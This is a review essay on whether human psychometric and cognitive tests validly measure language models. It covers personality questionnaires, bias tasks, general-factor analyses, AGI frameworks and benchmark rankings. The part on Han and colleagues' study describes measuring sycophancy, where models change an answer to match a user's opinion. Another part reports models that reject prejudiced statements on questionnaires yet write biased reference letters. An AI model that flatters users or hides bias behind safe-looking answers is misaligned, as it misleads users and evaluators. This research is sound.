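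The researchers then ran an exploratory analysis, which finds groups of items without specifying the groups in advance. People's answers mostly fell into the expected groups. In both GPT models, one group consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, such as "I rarely express my opinions in group meetings", where agreement counts against extraversion. If a model agrees with more statements on some runs than on others, regardless of their content, its scores on the reversed items will rise and fall together. That would explain the group without any personality trait. Repeating the analysis at ten fixed temperatures did not produce a sensible structure.

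This is good evidence that differences between a model's runs are not differences in the six traits, but weaker evidence that the model lacks those traits, because random variation within one test taker need not follow the pattern found between people.

Total scores alone would have made GPT-4 look better. People who score high on honesty-humility tend to score low on the dark traits, and the table shows these correlations for each group.

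| Dark trait | People | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful psychopathy | −0.57 | 0.41 | −0.24 | −0.02 |
| Grandiose entitlement | −0.50 | 0.41 | −0.22 | −0.13 |
| Sadistic cruelty | −0.33 | 0.40 | −0.22 | No variation |
| Entitlement rage | −0.37 | 0.41 | −0.23 | −0.11 |

GPT-4's four correlations all have the right sign, so Peereboom and colleagues warn that someone who looked only at total scores might have declared the questionnaires valid for it. But the four correlations are almost identical to one another, as are GPT-3.5 Turbo's, while people's vary much more. We would expect this if the four dark scales all measured the same thing in a model, perhaps its general readiness to agree.

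### Sexism scores and reference letters

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, treated each model as one test taker. They gave 17 models established questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. Three correlations between the scores had the sign that theory predicts:

- Sexism and racism: 0.47.
- Respect for authority and "benevolent" sexism, the belief that women are pure and need men's protection: 0.43.
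- Concern for fairness and hostile sexism: −0.37.

With 17 models, a correlation must exceed about 0.48 to be significant by the usual two-sided test. A one-sided test, which is defensible because the researchers predicted the signs, requires about 0.41. Several models also belong to the same families, so this convergent evidence, though encouraging, is limited.

The researchers then looked at what 16 of the models did in more realistic tasks. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotypical words. For words associated with women, such as "warm" and "caring", they calculated

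$$OR = \frac{\text{odds of such a word in letters for women}}{\text{odds of such a word in letters for men}}$$

If 60 of every 1,000 words in the women's letters are of this kind and 40 of every 1,000 in the men's, the ratio is (60/940)/(40/960), or about 1.5. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. To test for racism, the researchers had the models recommend neighbourhoods in ten American cities to users who said they were white or Black, then compared how prosperous the neighbourhoods were. To test morality, they had the models give advice on 227 dilemmas, and GPT-4o judged which values the advice supported.

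None of the questionnaires predicted behaviour well. The correlations were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative, so models that looked less prejudiced on the questionnaires tended to show more bias in the tasks. Gemini 2.5 Flash, for example, had a low sexism score but filled women's letters with words about warmth and generosity. By contrast, people who score higher on the sexism questionnaire tend to judge female job applicants more harshly.

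Unreliable scores can explain part of a weak correlation. If two measures have reliabilities $\rho_X$ and $\rho_Y$, the correlation we can expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_X\,\rho_Y}$$

A true correlation of 0.6 would shrink to 0.42 if both reliabilities were 0.7. Some models were unreliable. When the researchers reversed the order of the answer options, Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% of its answers on the sexism questionnaire. But unreliability pulls a correlation towards zero, and can make it negative only by chance in a small sample.

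Jung and colleagues suggest that a statement like "Women are too easily offended" triggers a model's safety training, while a request for a reference letter does not. This would explain why a model can reject a prejudiced statement but still produce biased output. Their results for racism fit this idea, since larger models within a family tended to score lower on the questionnaire but make more unequal recommendations. Larger models may be better at detecting loaded questions, and may also have learned more about which neighbourhoods are prosperous.

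The measure of behaviour may also be flawed. The published list of words associated with women includes "her" and "him" but not "his". If the researchers used it as printed, "her work" would count as stereotypical language and "his work" would not, so even an unbiased writer would get a ratio above 1. This flaw affects only one of five word categories and doesn't affect the housing task. Still, a failed prediction can be evidence of a problem with the outcome measure as well as with the questionnaire.

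### Self-reports and personas

Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, ran a similar check for personality. They gave twelve models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, questionnaires about the Big Five traits and self-control, followed by tasks adapted from psychology. In a gambling task, the model was told that some of 32 cards carried penalties and chose how many to turn over. A sycophancy test measured whether the model changed its answer to a moral dilemma when it saw the dilemma again with a user's opposing opinion. Other tasks measured stereotyping and how well a model's stated confidence matched its accuracy.

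About 24% of the links between self-reported traits and task behaviour were statistically significant. We would expect only about 5% if the self-reports had nothing to do with behaviour, so they may contain some information about it. But only 52% of the significant links ran in the direction found in people, close to the 50% expected by chance, so anyone who interpreted the scores as they would a person's would be wrong about half the time. The largest Qwen model did better, with 82% of its links in the human direction, though one good result among 12 models could be luck.

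The researchers looked for links within each model, across different prompts, temperatures and runs. This weakens the tests, because the researchers had found that chat training makes a model's self-description more stable, and a trait score that hardly changes can't predict much. They also found no consistent links when they pooled the models, but the pool was small.

Another experiment largely avoids this problem. Han and colleagues told the models to adopt an agreeable persona, and their self-reported agreeableness rose sharply. Agreeable people tend to conform more, but the models' sycophancy changed little or not at all, depending on the persona's wording. A persona with strong self-control likewise changed the models' self-reports without significantly changing how much they gambled.

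According to Jung and colleagues, Serapio-García and others found in 2023 that a personality test was highly reliable and valid for 8 of the 18 models they examined. Serapio-García's team too used personas to produce varied answers. This may be why their result was so much more favourable than that of Peereboom and colleagues, whose runs differed only in temperature and chance. Personas with different personalities give a questionnaire differences in personality to measure.

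The result suggests that in some models, questionnaire scores track the personality that a prompt describes, so they can help check whether the prompt has changed a model's self-description. The test fell short for the other ten models, so we can't assume it works for an untested one. A different set of personas might also have given a different result. Peereboom and colleagues add that the validation relied on total scores, the kind of evidence that, in their own study, made GPT-4 look better than it was.

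### What carries over to ability tests

The gap between self-reports and behaviour gives no reason to doubt ability tests, because a model's answer to a logic puzzle is a sample of the behaviour being tested rather than the model's description of itself.

The methods do carry over to ability tests, which can also correlate merely because they share a format. A model's high score on some reasoning tasks should also predict that it will do well on others. The usual problem with ability tests is that they all correlate so strongly with each other that it is hard to show that any of them measures a particular ability.

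### A general factor in 591 models

In people, scores on different ability tests correlate at about 0.45 to 0.50 on average. Psychologists summarise these correlations with a general factor, a single latent variable that typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in scores. In *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in language models. They took 3,862 models from a public leaderboard and removed near-duplicates, leaving 591. They chose 12 tests to represent four human abilities: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and knowledge of particular subjects.

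All the tests correlated positively, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for about 66% of the variation. The tests did not group into the four abilities they were meant to measure. For example, HellaSwag, in which a model picks the likeliest continuation of an everyday scene, was supposed to measure fluid reasoning. It correlated at only 0.45 with a mathematics test for the same ability, but at 0.95 with Winogrande, a reading test. HellaSwag and Winogrande both ask for a plausible completion of a text, which may affect scores more than the abilities the researchers assigned to them.

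Besides the general factor, Ilić and Gignac found a smaller one that combined reading with subject knowledge. Those two abilities correlated at 0.91 in a study of 6,701 schoolchildren, so this factor does not clearly distinguish AI models from people. The final statistical model fitted acceptably only after the researchers added three links between pairs of similar tests, one of them suggested by the software, so they should confirm it on new data.

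The general factor is stronger than in people partly because the tests were very long, with a median of 300 items, so random error hardly weakened the correlations. Among the six shortest tests, the average correlation was 0.63. The tests also covered a narrow range of abilities, leaving out memory, speed and spatial ability.

### Ability, achievement or size

A general factor means that models that do well on one test tend to do well on the others, but the statistics don't show why. The factor could reflect a general ability to solve new problems. It could also reflect achievement, if some developers trained their models more thoroughly on the subjects and question types in these tests, or it could reflect model size.

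Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects ability or achievement, and their data can't determine which. Most of the tests draw on school or professional knowledge, and all were public. If the factor reflects ability, a model's score on it should predict how well the model solves newly written problems unlike those in its training data. If it reflects achievement, the prediction should get worse as the problems become less familiar.

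They could test the role of size more directly. The general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, or weights, in a model. We can work out how much a correlation of that size could explain. When two tests $X$ and $Y$ both correlate with size $S$, the correlation between them that remains with size held constant is

$$r_{XY\cdot S} = \frac{r_{XY}-r_{XS}\,r_{YS}}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XS}^2)(1-r_{YS}^2)}}$$

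If the tests correlate at 0.73 with each other and at 0.54 with model size, controlling for size still leaves a correlation of about 0.62 between them. This probably understates the role of size, because the formula assumes a linear relationship, whereas scores rose fastest with extra parameters among small models. Hou and colleagues, who used the logarithm of size, found a stronger link.

*The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (Reddy, 2025) claims that human theories of intelligence do not apply to language models at all, but its scores can't support this. The paper reports that every model got 100% on the knowledge questions when a program looked for exact matches, while a language model acting as judge accepted only 25% to 62% of the answers. But its example shows exact matching rejecting a correct answer for being too wordy, and its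 abstract puts exact-match accuracy on these questions near zero. A marking error is a far more likely explanation than a deep incompatibility between minds, and the answers would need to be marked correctly before the scores could be used to draw conclusions about intelligence.

### Including size in the statistical model

Ryan Kearns addressed the problem of size in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, an Oxford master's thesis. Kearns used the scores of 4,395 models on 19 multiple-choice tasks from the benchmark BIG-Bench Hard, such as detecting sarcasm and tracking objects as people swap them. He predicted each task's scores from model size, then correlated the prediction errors between tasks. The average correlation fell from 0.64 for the original scores to 0.48 for the errors, so size explains some of the general tendency but far from all of it.

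The thesis then proposes a "structured capabilities model", which estimates abilities and the effect of size together. For a language model $j$ with $n_j$ parameters, its level of ability $k$ is

$$f_{jk} = w_k \log n_j + u_{jk}$$

and its score on task $i$, after a rescaling, is

$$y_{ij} = \sum_k L_{ik}\,f_{jk} + e_{ij}$$

The weight $w_k$ is how much ability $k$ depends on size, and $u_{jk}$ is how far the model's ability is above or below what its size predicts. $L_{ik}$ is the factor loading of the task on the ability, and $e_{ij}$ covers effects specific to the task, such as its answer format. The rescaling accounts for accuracy rising along an S-shaped curve, from the level of guessing up to 100%.

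The table compares three versions of the analysis, each with five factors. RMSEA measures misfit, so lower is better. The last column shows how much of the variation common to the tasks each of the largest factors explains.

| Version | RMSEA | Largest factors |
|---|---|---|
| Raw scores, size left out | 0.088 | 72%, 16% |
| Rescaled scores, size left out | 0.062 | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Rescaled scores, size included | 0.068 | 41%, 36%, 14% |

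Kearns concludes that the dominant factor in the first row was a proxy for size, and that the new model removes it. The second row gives reason to doubt this, because the dominant factor had already broken up when the scores were rescaled, before size was taken into account. Several factors of similar strength can also correlate with one another, and a general factor could still explain those correlations.

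Including size made the overall fit slightly worse but improved AIC and BIC, two criteria that balance how probable a statistical model makes the data against how many quantities it estimates. On the rescaled scores, AIC fell from 222,038 to 218,743 (lower is better). So there is a reasonable case for including size, but including it does not make the general factor disappear.

Kearns interprets the three main factors as simple counting and parsing, judgements about meaning, and multi-step reasoning, but chose these labels after the analysis. A stricter test would assign tasks to abilities in advance and check whether new data fit those assignments.

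The thesis also tests how well its ability estimates predict held-out scores. Kearns left out one task at a time and estimated each AI model's abilities from the other 18. Kearns then used the lowest 80% of scores on the missing task to work out how those abilities relate to it, and predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16 for the structured model, 1.47 for an earlier method that does not allow for errors specific to each task, and 3.56 for predictions from model size alone.

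The structured model's advantage over the earlier method is not statistically significant (p = 0.64), and about 70% of it comes from a single task, which involves working out when something could have happened. A task-by-task comparison suits the data better but still gives a p-value of about 0.18. The advantage over size is much more convincing, because the structured model did better on all 19 tasks.

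This is some of the best evidence that models' scores reflect something broader than the particular task and distinct from model size. It doesn't show that this is reasoning, because training data and skill at multiple-choice questions could also affect scores on many tasks at once. The leaderboard closed in March 2025, so the data don't include the strongest current models.

### Benchmarks, games and cognitive tests

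If a test of working memory measures working memory in models, its scores should correlate more with tasks that require holding information in mind than with tasks that don't. In *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests*, Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) took this approach with eight models with public weights, comparing cognitive tests with two question-and-answer benchmarks and with conversational games. In one game, a model must get another player to guess a word without using certain obvious clues. In another, it fills in a form with a service agent and must keep track of what the agent already knows.

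Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B are about the same size and had similar benchmark scores, but they performed very differently in several games. Scores on tests of logical and causal reasoning correlated with both benchmark and game scores. Working memory and emotional intelligence scores correlated significantly only with game scores, which seems plausible, since players have to remember earlier turns and understand each other.

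Eight models are too few to support this contrast for working memory. The researchers used Kendall's tau, which takes every pair of models and asks whether two tests rank them in the same order:

$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{P + Q}$$

If we ignore ties, tau is the number of pairs of models that two tests rank in the same order, minus the number they rank in the opposite order, divided by the total number of pairs. The working memory test had a tau of 0.62 with the form-filling game, which was significant, and 0.50 with the benchmark MMLU, which was not. With eight models, and so 28 pairs, that difference is equivalent to about two pairs switching order. The gap was much larger for emotional intelligence, with a tau of 0.98 for the game and 0.36 for MMLU, but this result comes from one test and the same eight models. Momentè and colleagues call this part of their analysis speculative.

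### Level on an index, 17 points apart at work

Most people who look at a benchmark score want to know how useful a model will be to them. For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, published on 17 November 2026, the research group Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. None of the models met that standard on any task. Two of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, roughly tie on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. On Epoch's own tasks, however, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2.

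Two models are too few to show how well the index predicts performance at work in general. It may predict this quite well across a wider range of models, since those from a few years ago would surely do worse on both the index and the work. But the best models differ little on the index, and other qualities can easily matter more. In the research tasks, Epoch found that models relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings. A benchmark of questions with known answers seldom tests for either weakness. Someone choosing between these two models for research would therefore learn more from trying both on a few of their own tasks than from the index.

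## Whether to keep human tests, adapt them or build new ones

Few human tests have passed these checks on language models, and for most tests nobody has tried. Researchers disagree about what to do next. They take roughly four positions:

- Stop giving models human tests, and build tests of traits defined for AI.
- Start from theories of human ability, and revise them where they don't fit models.
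- Give people and models the same tasks, and compare the results task by task.
- Use tests only to rank models against each other.

Someone can hold more than one of these views, because they suit different questions.

### Defining traits for AI

Sühr and colleagues want researchers to stop using human tests on models. Researchers usually give a model a test calibrated on people and treat the score as a measurement of the same human trait, without checking that the trait and the scoring still apply. Sühr and colleagues call this an "ontological error", a mistake about what kind of thing exists.

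Their best argument is that many studies of this kind could hardly have failed. A typical one gives a model a Big Five questionnaire and finds that its average scores are close to people's. In one human sample, the averages for the five traits ran from 2.89 to 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5. Suppose a program ignores the questions and answers $k$ every time, and half of the statements are reverse-scored. Its average is

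$$\frac{k + (6-k)}{2} = 3$$

whatever $k$ is. A program with no personality at all would look like a fairly ordinary person. Sühr and colleagues borrow a rule from Paul Meehl, the co-author of the 1955 paper on construct validity, that a theory gains support only by surviving tests that put it in "grave danger". A comparison of averages puts the claim that a model has a personality in almost none.

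They find the same overconfidence in how people describe benchmarks. Developers of early benchmarks presented them as datasets for checking a program's accuracy. More recently, the developers of MMLU-Pro described MMLU and two other benchmarks as measures of "general intelligence", although their creators had never claimed this.

Sühr and colleagues would start from behaviour that differs between models. They suggest that anxiety may not be meaningful in a model, and that some traits that matter in models may not be meaningful in people. They don't propose a list of such traits, but Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin (2026), of the company Evolutionairy AI, do so in *Machine Psychometrics*. They want to give each version of a model a profile instead of a rank, covering qualities such as calibration, resistance to suggestion, keeping track of where information came from, and stability when the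 context changes.

Calibration is a good candidate for such a profile because it needs no human norms. If a model assigns 80% confidence to each of 100 answers and gets 60 right, it is overconfident by 20 percentage points. Resistance to suggestion is harder to define, because a model that changes its answer when a user objects may be giving in to pressure or correcting a mistake. Psychologists also measure both qualities in people, so even tests built for AI tend to start from concepts in human psychology.

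The main objection is that new tests will face most of the old problems. Sühr and colleagues leave open the familiar questions of who the test taker is, how to sample models and how to keep up with new ones. They also raise the new questions of which traits are worth defining and how researchers can best use their power to alter a model and test it again. Until someone answers these questions, a new test of "context stability" is no better validated than digit span, and it also lacks human results for comparison.

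An advantage of a new test is that its authority doesn't come from a century of research on people, so readers are less likely to assume that a high score for context stability means the same in a model as in a person. But its developers would have to choose its name carefully. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin call their profile a "Machine Mindprint", which encourages the assumptions that Sühr and colleagues want to avoid.

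### Starting from human abilities

Freiesleben would begin with human theories, partly because people understand a word like "reasoning" in its human sense. This is the best argument for the approach, because a researcher who invents a new construct and calls it reasoning will lead people to expect human-like abilities from a model that the researcher hasn't tested for.

Sühr and colleagues agree with Freiesleben more than their paper's title suggests. They consider defining "machine intelligence" as the amount of computing power used in training, which might explain why so many benchmarks correlate, but reject the idea because people already expect "intelligence" to mean other things. They think a test that claims to measure a trait with a clear human counterpart should fit the relations that psychologists have established for that trait in people. This is close to what Freiesleben requires.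 The main difference is that, while the evidence is missing, Sühr and colleagues would stop using the human construct and Freiesleben would use it as a hypothesis.

Another advantage of a human theory is that it makes predictions before any model is tested. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory predicts which abilities should correlate, so models' scores can contradict it. If researchers instead invent constructs to describe scores they have already seen, even worthless constructs will fit those scores well, and testing them requires new data.

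Critics can answer that the scores have already contradicted the theory. For example, Ilić and Gignac could not fit its structure to models' results. If researchers keep revising the theory after each failure, test results may never be able to refute it.

The reply is that psychologists also revise their theories, and separated working memory from short-term memory only after decades of experiments. That seems fair, provided the revisions have a limit. Researchers could state before collecting data which failed predictions would lead them to change the theory and which would lead them to stop using the word.

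### Giving people and models the same tasks

One could also leave the theory of abilities alone and see how models do on tasks that people do. The most ambitious version so far is *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025). It defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches a well-educated adult in both the range and the level of its mental abilities. The paper takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, adapts human tests of each, and gives each ability a tenth of the total score. An AI that scored 100% would count as AGI.

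| Ability (10 points each) | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing new long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Total for all ten abilities | 27 | 57 |

These scores are from 2025, and the strongest models have improved a great deal since. The uneven profile is more interesting than the totals. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics but none for storing new memories, which includes recalling the next day what a user had said. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that a total can hide such gaps, since an AI that scores 90% might still have a form of amnesia.

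Most of their tests are descriptions of tasks with a few examples, so a tester can use new questions or rephrase old ones. This makes it harder for developers to train for the test, but two testers could give the same model different scores. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the deeper, still open question of whether the adapted items measure the same property in machines, which the evidence supporting the theory in people can't answer.

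In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a more careful plan, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). The paper criticises earlier efforts, including Hendrycks and colleagues', for lacking robust comparisons with people, and proposes ten faculties of its own. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and managing one's own thinking) and executive functions. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

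Their protocol has three stages:

1. Test the AI system on many tasks for each faculty. The tasks should be private, vary in format and difficulty, and go through an independent audit.
2. Give the same tasks to a large sample of adults who are representative of the population and have finished secondary school. They should get the same instructions and the same tools as the AI system.
3. For each faculty, work out what percentage of these people the system outperforms.

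The list of faculties shows how researchers might revise a theory of human cognition. It includes the ability to take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, which people lack. Burnell and colleagues suggest that an AGI should understand a text at least as well as a person who reads it.

They name construct validity, the quality of the tasks and the randomness of models' answers as three main sources of uncertainty in the results, and they want researchers to quantify that uncertainty. They also admit that nobody has yet shown how the ten faculties relate to performance in real work. But they don't mention measurement invariance, and the protocol includes no check that the tasks work in the same way for people and AI systems.

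This gap matters for the third stage. Suppose a set of reasoning tasks has 50 problems in words and 50 in diagrams, and the median person solves 30 of each. A model that solves all 50 problems in words but only 10 of those in diagrams also scores 60. Its profile would put it at the 50th percentile for reasoning, although it might beat nearly everyone at one kind of problem and lose to nearly everyone at the other. An analysis of differential item functioning would reveal this. The protocol would supply the human data for such an analysis, but finding enough independent models would be harder.

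People and models can get equal scores on a task without having equal abilities, which is an obvious objection to comparing them task by task. Burnell and colleagues can reply that their framework describes what a system can accomplish, not how. This defends a statement like "the model solved more of these problems than 80% of adults" well, but is weaker for "the model is at the 80th percentile for reasoning", which also covers problems nobody has tried. They recommend testing a system separately on the actual work before it is deployed, which reduces the harm that a mistaken profile could do.

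### Likeness without right answers

*CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares people and models without claiming to measure an ability. It uses 258 experiments from 100 published papers, mostly on commonsense reasoning, to test 50 models released between April 2024 and April 2026. Many of the questions have no right answer. For example, a question might ask how much each of several people is to blame for an accident. The paper therefore scores models on how closely their answers resemble people's.

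An AI agent turned each experiment into a standard file, and a researcher checked the file against the original and had the agent correct it. Software then used the file to produce a web page for people and a prompt for models. People and models therefore got closely matched instructions and options, which removes one common source of unfair comparisons.

The main score is $R^2$, the squared correlation between people's average answers and the model's. To estimate how high it could reasonably go, Wu and colleagues split the human participants into random halves, compared the halves with each other, and corrected for the smaller group size.

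| Type of experiment | Best model | Human halves |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.59 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| Video | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Larger models resembled people more. Among models with public weights, newer ones did no better on text and images than older ones of the same size.

Wu and colleagues also checked whether noisy human data or contamination could explain the gap. They repeated 15 of the experiments with 521 new participants, whose averages agreed with the original ones at 0.84, compared with 0.62 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Noise therefore can't explain most of the gap in those experiments. Contamination seems to have had little effect on the scores. Gemini could name the source paper for 29 of 175 experiments, but its likeness scores were not significantly higher when its guess was closer to the right title.

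They also considered whether models answer differently from people because the models are better at the tasks. In the 11 experiments with published accuracy figures, people got 79% right and Gemini got 73%. Gemini's answers were most like people's in the experiments where its accuracy was highest relative to theirs, but 11 experiments are too few to settle the question.

$R^2$ can miss large differences between a model's answers and people's. Suppose people give three characters average blame ratings of 20, 40 and 60. A model that answers 60, 70 and 80 blames everyone more but still gets a perfect $R^2$ of 1. A model that reverses the order and answers 60, 40 and 20 also gets 1, because $R^2$ squares the correlation. Wu and colleagues also measured the distance between the full distributions of answers, which would detect both kinds of difference. By that measure, the distance between the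 best model and people on text was about twice the distance between the two halves of the human sample.

Measuring how closely a model resembles people makes sense for someone who wants to simulate human participants, and perhaps for someone designing an assistant that has to anticipate what its users will think. But a close resemblance doesn't show that the model's answers are good, since a model that blames the wrong person for an accident because most people do would score well.

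### Ranking models and claiming nothing more

Moritz Hardt defends a more modest use of tests in an essay for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Hardt accepts nearly all the usual complaints about benchmarks, including that they mislead us when we compare people with machines. But the field has made real progress over decades in which developers competed on benchmarks, and Hardt wants to know why this worked.

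Rankings carry over from one test to another even when scores don't. In the 2010s, researchers tested image-recognition programs on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures of ten things such as frogs and ships, and on the much larger ImageNet. The programs came out in largely the same order on both. Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset meant to be as unlike ImageNet as possible. When they trained the main programs of the 2010s on it from scratch, the order was again the same. But accuracy changed a lot between datasets, even similar ones.

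Claiming only that program A is better than program B for a certain sort of task takes much less evidence than claiming that A has a certain level of visual understanding, because it doesn't require defining a construct or matching a human scale. The task still has to resemble the ones people care about.

These rankings were stable because the programs had learned from the same data. Language models, however, are trained on different collections of text, which their developers often keep secret, and some collections contain far more material like the test than others. Hardt compares the models to students who may do better in an exam only because they prepared more. The remedy is to give every model the same training on the task before testing it.

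There is some evidence that this works. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) compared how models ranked on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The two rankings differed substantially at first and became much more alike once every model had trained for the task. Rankings that already agreed still agreed after the training. But practice also changes what the ranking measures. A company that will use a model as supplied should care how well it does with only the preparation, if any, that its developer gave it.

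Combining many tasks into one ranking causes another problem. Hardt points out that adding weak models to a benchmark can change the order of the best ones. Suppose a benchmark averages each model's rank over three tasks. Models A and B are the best two, and someone adds two weak models, C and D.

| Task | Order with two models | Order with four models |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A, B | A, B, C, D |
| Chemistry | A, B | A, B, C, D |
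| Translation | B, A | B, C, D, A |
| Average rank of A | 1.33 | 2.00 |
| Average rank of B | 1.67 | 1.67 |

Model A leads at first, but B leads after the additions, although neither model has changed. Averaging scores instead of ranks avoids this particular reversal, but it requires deciding how many points in law are worth one point in translation.

Stable rankings of models don't justify ranking people among them. A change that makes a test harder for one model often makes it harder for the others too, but it may not affect people. Suppose three models score 90%, 85% and 80% on a test and people score 84%. On a fresh version, the models might drop to 80%, 75% and 70% while people stay at 84%. The order of the models is the same, but people have moved from third place to first. Lewis and Mitchell saw a real reversal of this kind when they moved the gap in their digit grids, because the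 scores of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both fell and people's did not. Sühr and colleagues add that Hardt's remedy can't be applied here, because a person and a model can't be made to learn from the same data.

The main weakness of ranking is that people usually want to know more than which model is best. A hospital may learn that one model ranks first out of 20 and still not know whether it is good enough to use. Hardt could reply that rankings were never meant to show this, and that the hospital should test the model on the hospital's own tasks. This seems right, but neither a ranking nor a test of that kind would support many of the claims that developers, journalists and scientists most want to make.

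### How psychologists test animals and infants

Psychologists have long studied minds that they can't assume are like an adult human's. Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz (2025), in *Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers*, think AI researchers should learn from comparative psychology, the study of animal minds. Researchers in that field have had to avoid crediting an animal with an ability it lacks, as people did with Clever Hans, and also avoid missing an ability because the test doesn't suit the animal.

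Early researchers made the second mistake with dogs. In their test, an experimenter puts a treat in a container, moves the container behind a screen, leaves the treat there and shows the dog the empty container. Dogs often fail to find the treat, so the researchers concluded that dogs can't keep track of hidden objects. Later work showed that the container distracts the dogs, and they follow it instead. Other tests now suggest that dogs understand that hidden objects still exist.

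Voudouris and colleagues see a parallel in arithmetic. Tokenisation can split long numbers into irregular pieces, which makes a sum like 100100100 + 999999 awkward for a language model. Performance improves greatly when researchers reduce this tokenisation problem.

Ruling out other explanations can take many years. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* describes a 2007 experiment in which babies watched a wooden circle that seemed to be trying to climb a hill. In one scene a triangle pushed it up, and in another a square pushed it down. Nearly all the babies then reached for the triangle, and the researchers concluded that babies prefer those who help others.

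In 2012 another group noticed that the circle bounced when it reached the top, which happened only in the helpful scene. They varied the bouncing and found that babies preferred whichever character appeared in the scene with the bounce. When the circle bounced in both scenes, the babies split evenly. The original study's lead researcher replied in 2015 that small changes in the new scenes may have stopped babies from seeing that the circle wanted to climb. In 2024, a much larger study in 37 laboratories found no significant preference for the helper.

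Mitchell regrets that such exchanges are rare in AI, where conferences tend to dismiss follow-up studies as lacking novelty. The speed of AI development also makes them harder, since a model from 2007 would have been out of use long before the debate about it ended.

Comparative psychology is a method compatible with all four positions. Researchers can use it whether they borrow a construct from human psychology or define a new one. They can also borrow its experiments. *The Animal-AI Environment* (2023) describes a virtual laboratory in which AI systems face physical puzzles adapted from animal research, such as keeping track of an object that goes out of sight.

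The approach has one serious limit, which is that a control condition can lose its value once researchers publish it. Unlike a dog, a language model may have been trained on papers about how language models fail.

### What to do next about working memory

Working memory is a good test of these approaches, partly because they define it differently. Hendrycks and colleagues treat the text a model can take in at once as its working memory. One of their sample tasks is to add the number 40 to the list 10, 20, 30 and then reverse it. Both GPT-4 and GPT-5 got full marks for working memory with text and lost points only on sound, images and video. Burnell and colleagues define working memory as manipulating information internally in pursuit of a goal, and they list it under executive functions instead of memory. Copying a list from the input would count for little under this definition. It is less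 clear whether a reasoning model's long written working would count as "internal".

Someone who agrees with Sühr and colleagues would drop the name and study how models differ in keeping track of things. The researcher could vary the number of items, how often they change, how much unrelated text separates them and whether the model may write notes, then see which difficulties correlate across many unrelated models. If the amount of unrelated text mattered a great deal and the number of items hardly at all, that would suggest a trait with no close human equivalent. The researcher would then check whether the trait predicts something useful, such as mistakes in long customer conversations.

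A researcher who starts from the human theory would expect digit span and n-back to correlate in models, as they do in people, but in Hou and colleagues' study they hardly did. One possible reason is that the models could reread everything. To test this, the researcher could send each digit or letter in a separate request, with only a short note that the model wrote at the previous step. If the two tasks then correlated as they do in people, the researcher could keep the theory on the condition that models can't reread everything. If they didn't, the researcher might divide working memory into two abilities for models, or stop using the term. The experiment would measure how well a model uses a limited store, not how large a store it has, because the researcher decides how long the note can be.

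The next step in Google DeepMind's protocol is to write new memory tasks in several formats and give them to models and to a large, representative sample of adults. Models can look back at the list they are asked to remember, so the researcher has to decide whether people may do the same. Haznitrama and colleagues tried both conditions with 11 people. A larger study could report two percentiles for each model, one for each condition. For example, a model might beat 99% of people who had to remember the list but only 60% of people who could see it. The difference would show how much of the model's advantage came from having the list in front of it.

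To study instead how closely a model resembles people, the researcher could compare their patterns of errors. People usually recall the first and last items on a list best, and a model may or may not do the same. Wu and colleagues could not yet add Haznitrama's box-opening task to CogGym, because their software doesn't support tasks whose later steps depend on earlier answers.

Hardt's approach needs no definition of working memory. The researcher would choose a job that involves keeping track of things, such as updating a warehouse's stock through 40 deliveries and sales. The researcher would give every model the same practice, rank the models, and check whether the order holds for a related job, such as updating bank balances. If it does, a buyer could use the ranking to choose a model for similar work, but not to compare a model with a human clerk.

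A comparative psychologist would look for reasons other than tracking ability that a model might pass or fail the warehouse task. If the final stock figure appears in the text, a model could find it without tracking anything, so some versions should leave it out. A model could also track the stock correctly but get the sums wrong because long figures break into awkward tokens, so other versions should use small numbers. The researcher should also give both versions to people, in case one is simply harder.
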